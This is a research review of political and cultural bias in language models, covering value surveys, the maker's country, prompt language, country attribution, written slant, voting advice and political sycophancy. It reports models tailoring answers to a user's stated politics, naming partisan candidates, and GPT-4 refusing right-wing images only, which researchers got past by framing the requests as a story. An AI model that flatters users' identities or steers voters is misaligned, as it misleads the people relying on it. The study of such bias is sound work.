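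Country mattered much less for most models on a subset of 21 questions about basic values, in which respondents say how similar they are to an imaginary person described in the question. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the other questions, on subjects such as climate change and gay rights, may capture a country's political climate and media more than its deeper values. For example, two people can value tradition equally but disagree about adoption by same-sex couples. Whether a model appears to have "Swedish values" could therefore depend on which kind of question the researcher asked.

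### From the nearest country to a culture

A model can get a high alignment score by answering near the middle of the scale, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that its outlook is close to anyone's. Suppose three people answer 1, 5 and 9 on the trust question. A model that answers 5 gets an average score of 0.76, while a model that answers 9 gets 0.64. Wightman and colleagues single out two models for tending to answer at the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which also have the highest overall scores. Their checks indicate that this tendency doesn't explain the main differences between groups, though it may contribute for those two models.

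*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a similar problem with a different survey. Models answered for many countries, and their answers for all of them clustered near the middle of the scales. A country whose real values are average will then seem well represented, even if the model barely distinguishes it from its neighbours.

At the other extreme, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two other models in Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment always gave the maximum score of 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose it. Any set of answers has a nearest country on the map, even if no population would answer that way. Comparing whole distributions, for instance with the Wasserstein distance, is therefore more informative than comparing points.

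The country a model seems closest to may also depend on the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of the countries' answers (0.114). A model could therefore seem closest to Germany in one format and to Turkey in another, even though the questions mean the same thing.

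Khan and colleagues also tested whether similarity on a few topics carries over to others, using Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Groupings of countries based on one or two dimensions agreed with those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so it is generally hard to infer a culture from a few questions. A model that resembles Swedes on trust may therefore not resemble them on authority.

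Khan and colleagues' last experiment concerned a well-known finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made GPT-4o choose between people from two countries, its choices produced a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. Other researchers can reproduce the ranking, but it appears only when the model has to choose one of the two people.

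These objections weaken claims about which country a model is closest to on the map more than they weaken the broad finding that models lean Western. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place leaned towards self-expression values, and newer models showed the preference for richer and more educated Europeans in a different survey. But both experiments used English, and neither shows that a model holds a country's culture in the way its people do.

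### The country of the maker

Models might also reflect the politics of the companies and countries that build them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) tested this without a questionnaire. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues first asked a model to describe a political figure, for example with the prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral. They repeated this with 19 models and 3,991 figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

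They converted the five ratings to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and labelled the people being rated with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. If a model's ratings of three pro-EU politicians were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, its score for that tag would be the average, 0.67. They then subtracted the average for each tag and for each group of models, so the results show what a group favours relative to the others.

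Models from Western countries were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while the only two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, were relatively negative about them. The sharpest contrast was between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, and the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much higher.

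The language of the prompt had a similar effect. The models gave closely related results in English, French and Spanish, describing figures associated with peace, multiculturalism and the environment more favourably. In Russian, they were more positive about supporters of Russia, the Soviet Union and nationalisation.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, which doesn't match the companies' public reputations well. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to China and Russia.

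The paper's title overstates what this design can show. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure any creator's ideology, and they say they didn't try to identify the causes of the differences. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences could also come from the rating step. De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use the models.

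Other evidence links a model's answers less closely to its maker's country. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, told four models to vote as delegates on 5,602 UN General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2012, and compared their votes with those of 200 real delegations. Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese, tended to disagree with China. Gemini's votes matched those of 180 other delegations more closely than those of the United States. By contrast, Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models put harmony first. Research summarised in *Faithful or evasive?* found that models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by nationality. A maker's country probably does have some influence, most visibly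 on subjects such as Hong Kong where the government has an official line, but it is a poor guide to a model's answers in general.

### The language of the prompt

Buyl and colleagues compared six languages, and not every model supported all of them. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) covered every combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in total. The researchers converted the passages into numerical representations and trained a simple classifier to separate those in favour from those against. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two groups. A model's neutral point differs between languages if, for example, its neutral passages on environmental policy resemble its supportive ones more in Greek than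 in English.

Systematic differences between languages, topics and models made up only 12 per cent of the variation in the neutral point. Language accounted for 62 per cent of this systematic part, topic for 26 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent, so language explains about 7 per cent of the total variation. The other 88 per cent was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and came mostly from small differences in the wording of the request.

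No language had a consistent lean. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or reversed on another. The models shared this pattern, and the average of ten models predicted the results of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the pattern with World Values Survey data on the cultures of each language's speakers and found no match beyond chance. A simpler possible explanation is that all the models received the same translations. If the Greek phrase for a topic is slightly more loaded than the English one, it could shift all eleven models in the same direction.

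The small share attributed to the choice of model is compatible with Buyl and colleagues' findings. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model's neutral passages about a policy with the same model's arguments for and against it. If one company's model is more favourable to the policy in all three kinds of passage, this comparison removes most of that difference.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 answers that three models gave to personal dilemmas with World Values Survey data from ten countries. The models' advice was more individualist than the local public's values, most of all for Nigeria. But for Japan it was less individualist, and closer to an old stereotype of the country than to Japanese people's current survey answers. When the researchers switched from English to the local language, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist,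 while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Translating a prompt is therefore not a reliable way to obtain local values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) reached the same conclusion by comparing models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

### Attributing a policy or statement to a country

Some experiments keep the text the same and change only who supposedly supports it. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two fairly technical policies from 0 to 100, a shared digital platform for customs and a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. The prompt named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as the supporter. The models gave only a number in half of the experiment and added a brief justification in the other half. The table shows the average for both policies, first without a justification and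 then with one.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

Three of the models rated the same policy much lower when China or Russia supported it. Some of this could be a reasonable judgement about risk, because the supporter of a cyber platform affects how far other countries would trust it. Claude's answers fit this explanation fairly well, because nearly all of its penalty for Russian support came from the cyber platform. Russian support lowered its rating of the customs platform by only 1 point compared with American support. Gemini's answers don't fit, because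 Russian support lowered its rating of the customs platform by 48.5 points.

DeepSeek showed no clear preference when it didn't have to give reasons, but its score for Russian-backed policies fell by 33 points when it did. Asking for reasons raised Gemini's scores for China and Russia. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two policies and ten runs for each combination, but the shifts are too large to treat a model's scores, with or without reasons, as its settled attitude to a country.

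In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models' agreement with a statement depends on its stated author. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, and each model then rated its agreement with all of them under ten different attributions, for 192,000 ratings. Average agreement was above 90 per cent when the prompt named no author. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The fall was largest for DeepSeek, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

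DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a rating of 85 per cent when the author was "a person", and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning included the claim that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. DeepSeek seems to have rated how well the opinion fitted the author's nationality as well as the opinion itself, so hostility to Chinese people may not explain the lower rating. If a model does the same when it plays a Chinese survey respondent, it will leave out people who disagree with their government.

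## Political positions in what models write and recommend

People ask chatbots to write speeches, summaries and social media posts and, before elections, to advise them on how to vote. The day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. Few people ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so studies of what models write and recommend come closer to ordinary use than questionnaire studies do. But such text can't be tallied like questionnaire answers, so a person or program has to judge its political position.

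### Scoring free text

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models on 30 topics. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 ratings, comparing answers side by side without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, though a short instruction telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant they saw.

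Stanford's business school reports that the raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. Both groups read the same answers, so the difference must come from the raters. Their agreement on the direction is harder to dismiss, since Democrats had no obvious reason to see a slant towards their own side. But the ratings measure perception, and some readers might see an accurate summary of climate research as left-wing.

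The ranking of companies by how slanted people think their models are changed quickly. In May 2025, the Polarization Research Lab reported that people saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini as the most neutral. In *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers the major models released by late summer 2025, Hall writes that people judged Grok to be the most left-wing.

Language models are much cheaper judges than people. *PoliticsBench* uses three, chosen for their different political leans, to score role-play responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges first scored three control texts. The left-wing text averaged 50 and the right-wing text −62, but the balanced text averaged 15.5 instead of 0. All three judges gave the balanced text similar scores, so combining judges with different leans did not cancel the error.

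Seven of the eight models in the benchmark averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8. If 15.5 were the true centre, Claude's score would fall from 25 to 9, GPT's from 29 to 14, and Grok's from −8 to −23. One balanced text is not enough for a proper correction, but the error is large compared with the leans the benchmark reports.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in news classification, where models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2 per cent of "Far Left" content but only 2.0 per cent of "Far Right" content. Given the results of both studies, model judges may exaggerate the left lean of whatever they score, whereas one might expect a left-leaning judge to treat left-wing text as normal and neutral text as conservative.

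### GPT-4 writes for the average American

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had GPT-4 write paragraphs on themes such as the size of government and racial equality from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. They then used a smaller language model to measure how similar the "average" paragraph was to each of the other two, so they didn't have to ask anyone what counts as left-wing. The "average" paragraph was closer to the left-wing one on most themes, but closer to the right-wing one on American military supremacy.

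The weakness of this method is that GPT-4 also wrote the comparison texts. If its right-wing paragraphs are caricatures, a moderate paragraph will resemble the left-wing one more, even if its position is no closer to the left.

Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer 19 Pew questions 200 times as an average American. They put these answers and those of real average Americans on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared both, question by question, with the answers of real left-wing Americans. Across questions, a one-unit increase in the left-wing answers went with an increase of 0.75 in the simulated average American's answers, but only 0.45 in the real average American's. GPT-4's average American was therefore too far left. The test does not quite measure a default stance, because "average American" is itself a persona.

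The researchers repeated the writing test with images, which GPT-4 produced through OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, and found a broadly similar left lean. GPT-4 refused to produce images from a right-wing perspective on some themes but never refused a left-wing one, a difference that scoring only the finished work would miss. The researchers obtained the missing images by placing the requests within a story, and found nothing apparently offensive in them.

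### Six models and the Swedish election

The largest recent study of political writing by language models concerns the Swedish parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks such as opinion pieces, speeches and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that asked the model to present the proposal as a good idea, and a version that asked it to present the proposal as a bad idea. Six models each received the resulting 24,717 prompts, all in Swedish, for a total of 148,302.

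The models mostly argued the side the prompt asked for. When told to argue in favour, they did so in 83 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and when told to argue against, they did so in 97 to 99 per cent. Only the neutral third of the prompts, roughly 49,000 texts, can therefore show their default stances.

To score these, the researchers used a stance classifier, a program that decides whether a text supports or opposes one stated proposal. It does not need to know which side is left-wing, because the researchers bring in the politics afterwards by comparing the results with the parties' positions. The classifier was itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a planned check of 540 texts by human coders was still unfinished when the study came out. It sorted texts into five classes, worth +2 for only supportive, +1 for mostly supportive, 0 for balanced, −1 for mostly opposed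 and −2 for only opposed. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11, 1, 25, 17 and 20 texts in these classes, and refused three times:

position = (2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

GPT was the most cautious model. It wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine for Grok. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 proposals and DeepSeek on 38. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar positions across the proposals, while Grok's differed most on migration, crime and gender.

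| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

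The last two rows show a problem with the other five models' scores. On average, these models wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and repealing the existing gender law, which are opposite causes in Swedish politics. None of the five mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Much of this support probably comes from following the wording of the task. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which calls for arguments in favour. Wording can't explain Grok's results on gender, because its texts opposed one proposal and supported the other, taking the conservative side both times.

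Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that, of Sweden's eight parties, all six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats. Grok was practically as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model.

"Middle ground" may be too definite a term. The researchers gave every party a score of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, so a model that scored 0 on every proposal would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The actual distances were between 1.45 and 1.92. Text with weak or mixed stances would produce similar distances even if the model had no centrist views.

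Bruinsma and colleagues took their writing tasks from an earlier American study, and they contrast their result with its finding that all its models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that political context matters, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States. A model with the same positions in both countries would then look more moderate in Sweden.

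### Naming a candidate

Models gave much more partisan answers when researchers demanded a name. On 21 October 2026, the research team Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships. The prompt named the race but not the candidates, allowed the model to search the web, and told it to pick one person without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data, gives the counts for three runs of each race.

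| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Democrats among these | 97.4% | 8.3% |
| Republicans among these | 2.6% | 91.7% |

The percentages leave out refusals. With refusals included, GPT named a Democrat in 75 per cent of its answers and Grok named a Republican in 66 per cent, which is still a large difference between two models given identical questions.

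OpenAI replied that tests through the API, the interface for software developers, do not represent what people experience when they use ChatGPT. Convovo's own findings partly support this objection, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the question. But a company that built a voting guide on the API would not have that protection. Grok's API also added about 1,240 hidden tokens to each request, so instructions that the researchers could not see might have influenced Grok's choices.

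OpenAI, by contrast, said in a statement to Fox News, which Miller reported, that it tests its models for political bias with hundreds of prompts and on real traffic, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses show any detectable bias. That figure depends heavily on which responses the company counts. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, for example, 0.01 per cent of all responses could be as much as 1 per cent of the political ones. The figure also depends on what the company's scorer can detect. Journalists at the *Washington Post* put researchers' questions on contentious issues to the model behind ChatGPT, and it answered nearly all of them with left-leaning arguments only, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

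### Why essays and forced choices disagree

GPT wrote balanced text on most Swedish proposals but almost always named a Democrat when it named a major-party candidate. Differences in model version, language and country may explain part of this gap, but essays and one-name answers would produce different results even with the same model. An essay can give 55 per cent of its space to one side and 45 per cent to the other, while a one-name answer makes the same slight preference look complete. Grok wrote 25 balanced texts on a third legal gender, but a yes-or-no question would not allow a balanced answer.

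In most of the 479 races, the model also faces nearly the same decision, between a Democrat and a Republican, so a small but constant preference for one party is enough to produce a landslide. The result is good evidence of a consistent party preference under those conditions, but it doesn't establish that the model takes that party's side on many different issues.

In *PoliticsBench*, models took firmer positions when a role-play forced them to choose. The judges rated how firmly each response committed to a position, from 0 to 5, and the average rose from 3.1 for direct political questions to 4.5 in the role-play, where the models had to weigh loyalties and meet deadlines. The models' overall position on the left–right scale hardly moved between the first and last stages of the role-play. Forcing a choice may therefore exaggerate the strength of a model's lean without changing its direction.

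The writing tests are the more relevant evidence for someone who wants a policy brief. But a simulated survey respondent has to choose an option, as the models in the midterm test did, so balanced essays are little reassurance to a researcher building a silicon sample.

### Voting advice and its sources

A recommendation may also depend on what the model finds on the web. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models with web search which of eleven parties a voter should choose. They did this in the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, using 36,300 voter profiles that varied in gender, region and urban or rural home. Most profiles also stated an opinion on one of twelve issues, and a control group stated none.

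The voter's stated opinion mattered far more than anything else. Opposing an amendment to the constitution raised the probability that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points. Supporting the amendment raised the probability that it would recommend the governing Liberal Democrats by 50 to 68 points, while changing the voter from a man to a woman lowered that probability by at most 7 points. When the profile contained no opinion, the models recommended the Communists in 0 to 7.3 per cent of cases, three of the five favoured the Liberal Democrats, and the other two refused more than half the time. A general left-wing default therefore does not explain the results well.

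Left-wing opinions would be expected to lead to left-wing parties, but they don't by themselves explain why the models preferred the Communists to Reiwa and the Social Democrats, which held equally left-wing positions on the constitution and nuclear power. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this preference to the sources that models could reach. The Communist Party runs an open website where it publishes its own newspaper, *Akahata*, in the style of ordinary journalism, while major Japanese news companies have put up technical barriers to AI crawlers. The Communist website was among the most cited sources, and for GPT-5 Mini, party websites were the leading type of source in 42 per cent of responses. When asked to sort web addresses into news and public relations, the models often labelled party pages as news.

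The citations fit this explanation but do not prove it. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet showed the largest shifts towards the Communists. Gemini hardly ever included links, so we can tell almost nothing about what it read from its citations. The prompt also listed the parties in a fixed order, with the Communists ahead of Reiwa and the Social Democrats, and order can affect models' answers. The convergence itself seems robust, since Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in March with four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

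GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party to 21 per cent of voters with right-wing opinions, compared with 16 per cent of those with left-wing opinions. It declined for 38 per cent of voters who wanted stricter policies on foreign workers.

Miyazaki and Hall note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly committed to political neutrality. But even a model with no political lean in its weights could pass on the slant of the pages it retrieves. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) recommends that election commissions publish the parties' positions in machine-readable form, so that models have a neutral source to draw on.

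The American midterms also showed how easily one publisher can become a major source. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence their answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude first relied on non-profit organisations' voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

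However, a model can cite a source without adopting its politics. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about the Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*. Yet three weeks earlier, Convovo had found that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans when web search was on.

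## Experiments that change who is asking and in what setting

In the Japanese voting experiment, the recommendations followed the voter's stated opinion, as good voting advice should. A model's own worldview should not depend on who is asking, so researchers can test for such a worldview by asking the same question while changing what the prompt reveals about the asker or the task.

### The same questions from a Republican and a Democrat

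Törnberg and Schimmel ran this test in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30,990 responses using three instruments: the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, for which they had the answers of real Democrats and Republicans.

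When the prompt contained nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans' on 57 to 63 per cent of the panel questions, depending on the model, and on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 panel questions that divided the parties most.

They then added a single sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

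| Asker described in the prompt | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models reported that the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was conservative, all six models' answers were closer to the Republicans' on most of the 500 questions. Five of the six also crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass Test into right-wing territory, while GPT-4o moved only about halfway to it. Measured by the Wasserstein distance, the conservative cue moved answers 0.081 towards the Republicans, about eight times as far as the progressive cue moved them towards the Democrats (0.010).

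The last column of the table comes from a follow-up experiment on the 30 most partisan questions. Törnberg and Schimmel asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear, and then asked for its own answer. Even when the prompt did not describe the asker, the models picked the Democratic option as the one the asker wanted 75 per cent of the time. In another follow-up, the models were asked to describe the likely asker, and 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the default lean is partly accommodation. They think the models already answer as if the asker prefers left-wing answers, so a progressive cue adds little information.

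### The ceiling and the imagined academic

The effect of the conservative cue leaves little doubt that a stated identity changes the answers. It is harder to show that the default answers are also a response to an imagined asker. Part of the evidence is the asymmetry between the two cues, but a ceiling effect would produce the same asymmetry, because a model that already gives Democratic answers to three quarters of the questions can't move much further left, with or without an imagined asker.

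The conservative cue moved the share by more percentage points than the progressive cue, but the two effects are fairly similar relative to how far the share could move in each direction. From a default of 70 to 77 per cent, the share could rise by at most 23 to 30 points. The progressive cue raised it by 10 to 17 points, roughly a third to three quarters of the possible increase. The conservative cue lowered it by 28 to 62 points, roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the possible decrease.

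The main experiment recorded one answer per question and asker, and the Wasserstein distance between a single answer and a group that disagrees internally is never zero. In the invented gun-control question, where Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent across the four options, a model that picks A is 0.25 away from them. No other single option is closer, so a progressive cue can't reduce the distance. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs of each question, the movement towards the Democrats fell from 0.010 to about zero. The "eight times as far" ratio is therefore unreliable, although the difference between the two cues hardly changed.

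They also report that the models with the strongest left lean by default moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), and they take this as a sign of accommodation. But both variables in that correlation depend on the default score, so even if all six models gave a conservative the same answers, those that started further left would have moved further. The paper says that a ceiling would also predict this pattern, and six models are too few to show which explanation is right.

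The models' reports about what the asker wants have a similar weakness. A model may give a left-wing answer because it predicts that the asker wants one, or it may report that the asker wants a left-wing answer because it would give that answer anyway. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since each model gave its own answer and its report about the asker in the same reply. The models also placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is close to the midpoint.

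Changing the asker to someone less academic is a more direct test. If the lean were mainly an adjustment to academic askers, it should shrink when a retiree asks. On the 30 most partisan questions, "a retiree filling in a survey" moved the answers 0.032 away from the Democrats, and "an ordinary American" moved them 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican asker. An asker who claimed to be a university researcher made almost no difference on the larger set of questions. A simpler reading is that most of the default lean doesn't come from treating the asker as an academic, though models might also be adjusting their answers to the left for retirees. Törnberg and Schimmel call the default lean real and don't claim that it would disappear with a neutral prompt.

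The sentence Törnberg and Schimmel used is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could read it as a request for a conservative Republican's view. They concede that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes to their results. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models given invented biographies to act out also moved more readily towards right-authoritarian positions than left-libertarian ones. Playing a role and accommodating an asker can therefore produce similar results, at least in models that start on the left.

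### Contested words, premises and biographies

The words people use in a question can reveal their party, even though few people state it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built a dataset called POLI-SHIFT to measure how much such clues affect models' answers. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models either chose an answer on a five-point scale or wrote freely. Three of the ten models then scored the free text on the same scale.

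One treatment varied only a contested term in a question, for example "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". All ten models shifted towards the side that uses the term in the question, by an average of 0.74 points. Unlike the neutral rewordings in earlier questionnaire experiments, these changes shift answers in a predictable direction.

The shift changed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed commercial models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9 per cent. Even a model that answers two wordings the same way might answer a self-declared conservative differently.

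Another treatment changed the premise of the question. For example, one version of an immigration question might stress pressure on public services, and the other migrants' contribution to economic growth. This shifted answers by an average of 1.14 points. Although this shift is larger, it is weaker evidence that a model changed its position, because the two premises are separate claims and a model could consistently accept both.

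For the third treatment, the researchers returned to ordinary election-survey questions and put a short biography of the user before each one. They combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 profiles. Stated ideology affected the answers most in every model they analysed. The gap between answers given to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, so the models either inferred little about a user's politics from demographics alone or did not act on what they inferred.

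Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found an asymmetry that runs against the one in the American experiment. Terms and premises from the "pro" side moved answers by 0.74 points compared with the ordinary survey questions, while those from the "anti" side moved them by only 0.23. Liberal biographies also moved answers towards the pro side. That side doesn't coincide with the left on every topic (the topics include Brexit and the war in Ukraine), and the premise questions differ from the survey questions in more than their slant. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models move easily to the right and hardly at all to the left.

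### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user who says "I'm a conservative, and I think this regulation is killing our town" reveals both an identity and an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They wrote 450 short news items on American policy, each containing evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models to comment in up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine political types defined by Pew, some included a first-person opinion, and others did both or neither. Three language models then scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

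The researchers measured how easily a model's answers shift by taking the difference between its responses to right-wing and left-wing cues. When the prompt gave only the user's identity, the gap was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt gave only an opinion, Llama's gap was 10.3 and Kimi's was −5.2, meaning Kimi's answers moved away from the user's stated view. Across all 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76).

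So a model that tends not to flatter people's arguments may still adjust its comments to the kind of person they appear to be. When a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right. For every model, the identity and opinion cues together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and usually not much more than the stronger cue alone.

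Some of this adaptation is a response to the set-up. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which is close to a request for a tailored comment. The descriptions of the nine types also include their politics, which makes them much more informative than an age or an occupation. The scores are rough too. In a check of 100 responses to prompts with both cues, the model judges' average score correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings. The exact order of the 13 models is therefore uncertain, but a negative correlation this strong still suggests that accommodation isn't a single trait that one test can measure.

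Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models after assigning each a political persona. The persona changed where the model's comments started on the political scale, but barely changed how far the user's cues moved them. If the same holds for survey simulation, a simulated Republican's answers could still depend on who appears to be conducting the survey.

### Conversations and real accounts

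A one-sentence self-description is an unnatural way to begin a chat. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking about an issue. In every conversation, they then pressed the assistant twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers and counted refusals as results instead of discarding them.

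On abortion, the systems treated users differently. OpenAI's GPT took a position and adapted it to every kind of user. Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their views when it answered. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. An audit that discarded refusals would have missed Claude's most unusual behaviour, which was answering strong conservatives more often than other users. Averaging over users would have given Grok a single political score that matched neither its answers to conservatives nor its answers to liberals.

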